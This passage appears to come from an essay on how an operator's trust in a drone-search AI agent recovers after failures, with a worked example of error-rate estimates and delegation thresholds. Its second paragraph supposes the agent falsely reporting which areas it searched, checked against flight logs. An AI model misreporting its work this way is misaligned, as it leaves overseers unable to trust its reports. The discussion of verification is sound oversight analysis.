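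Suppose the operator's experience of the agent amounts to seven successes and three failures, all weighted equally, so they expect it to err in 30 per cent of areas. Three more successes would lower that to 23 per cent, below the 25 per cent at which unchecked delegation becomes worthwhile. Reaching 15 per cent, where the operator may have started, would take ten more successes instead of three. Delegation could therefore return after three successes, while a questionnaire still showed a clear loss of trust.

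The operator will see those three results only if they keep giving the agent some work. If they delegate the easier slopes and check the footage, each correct verdict counts towards the agent's record. After a false report, the operator would also have to compare what the agent says it searched with the drones' flight logs, because good results on the slopes it did search wouldn't show that it had started reporting honestly.
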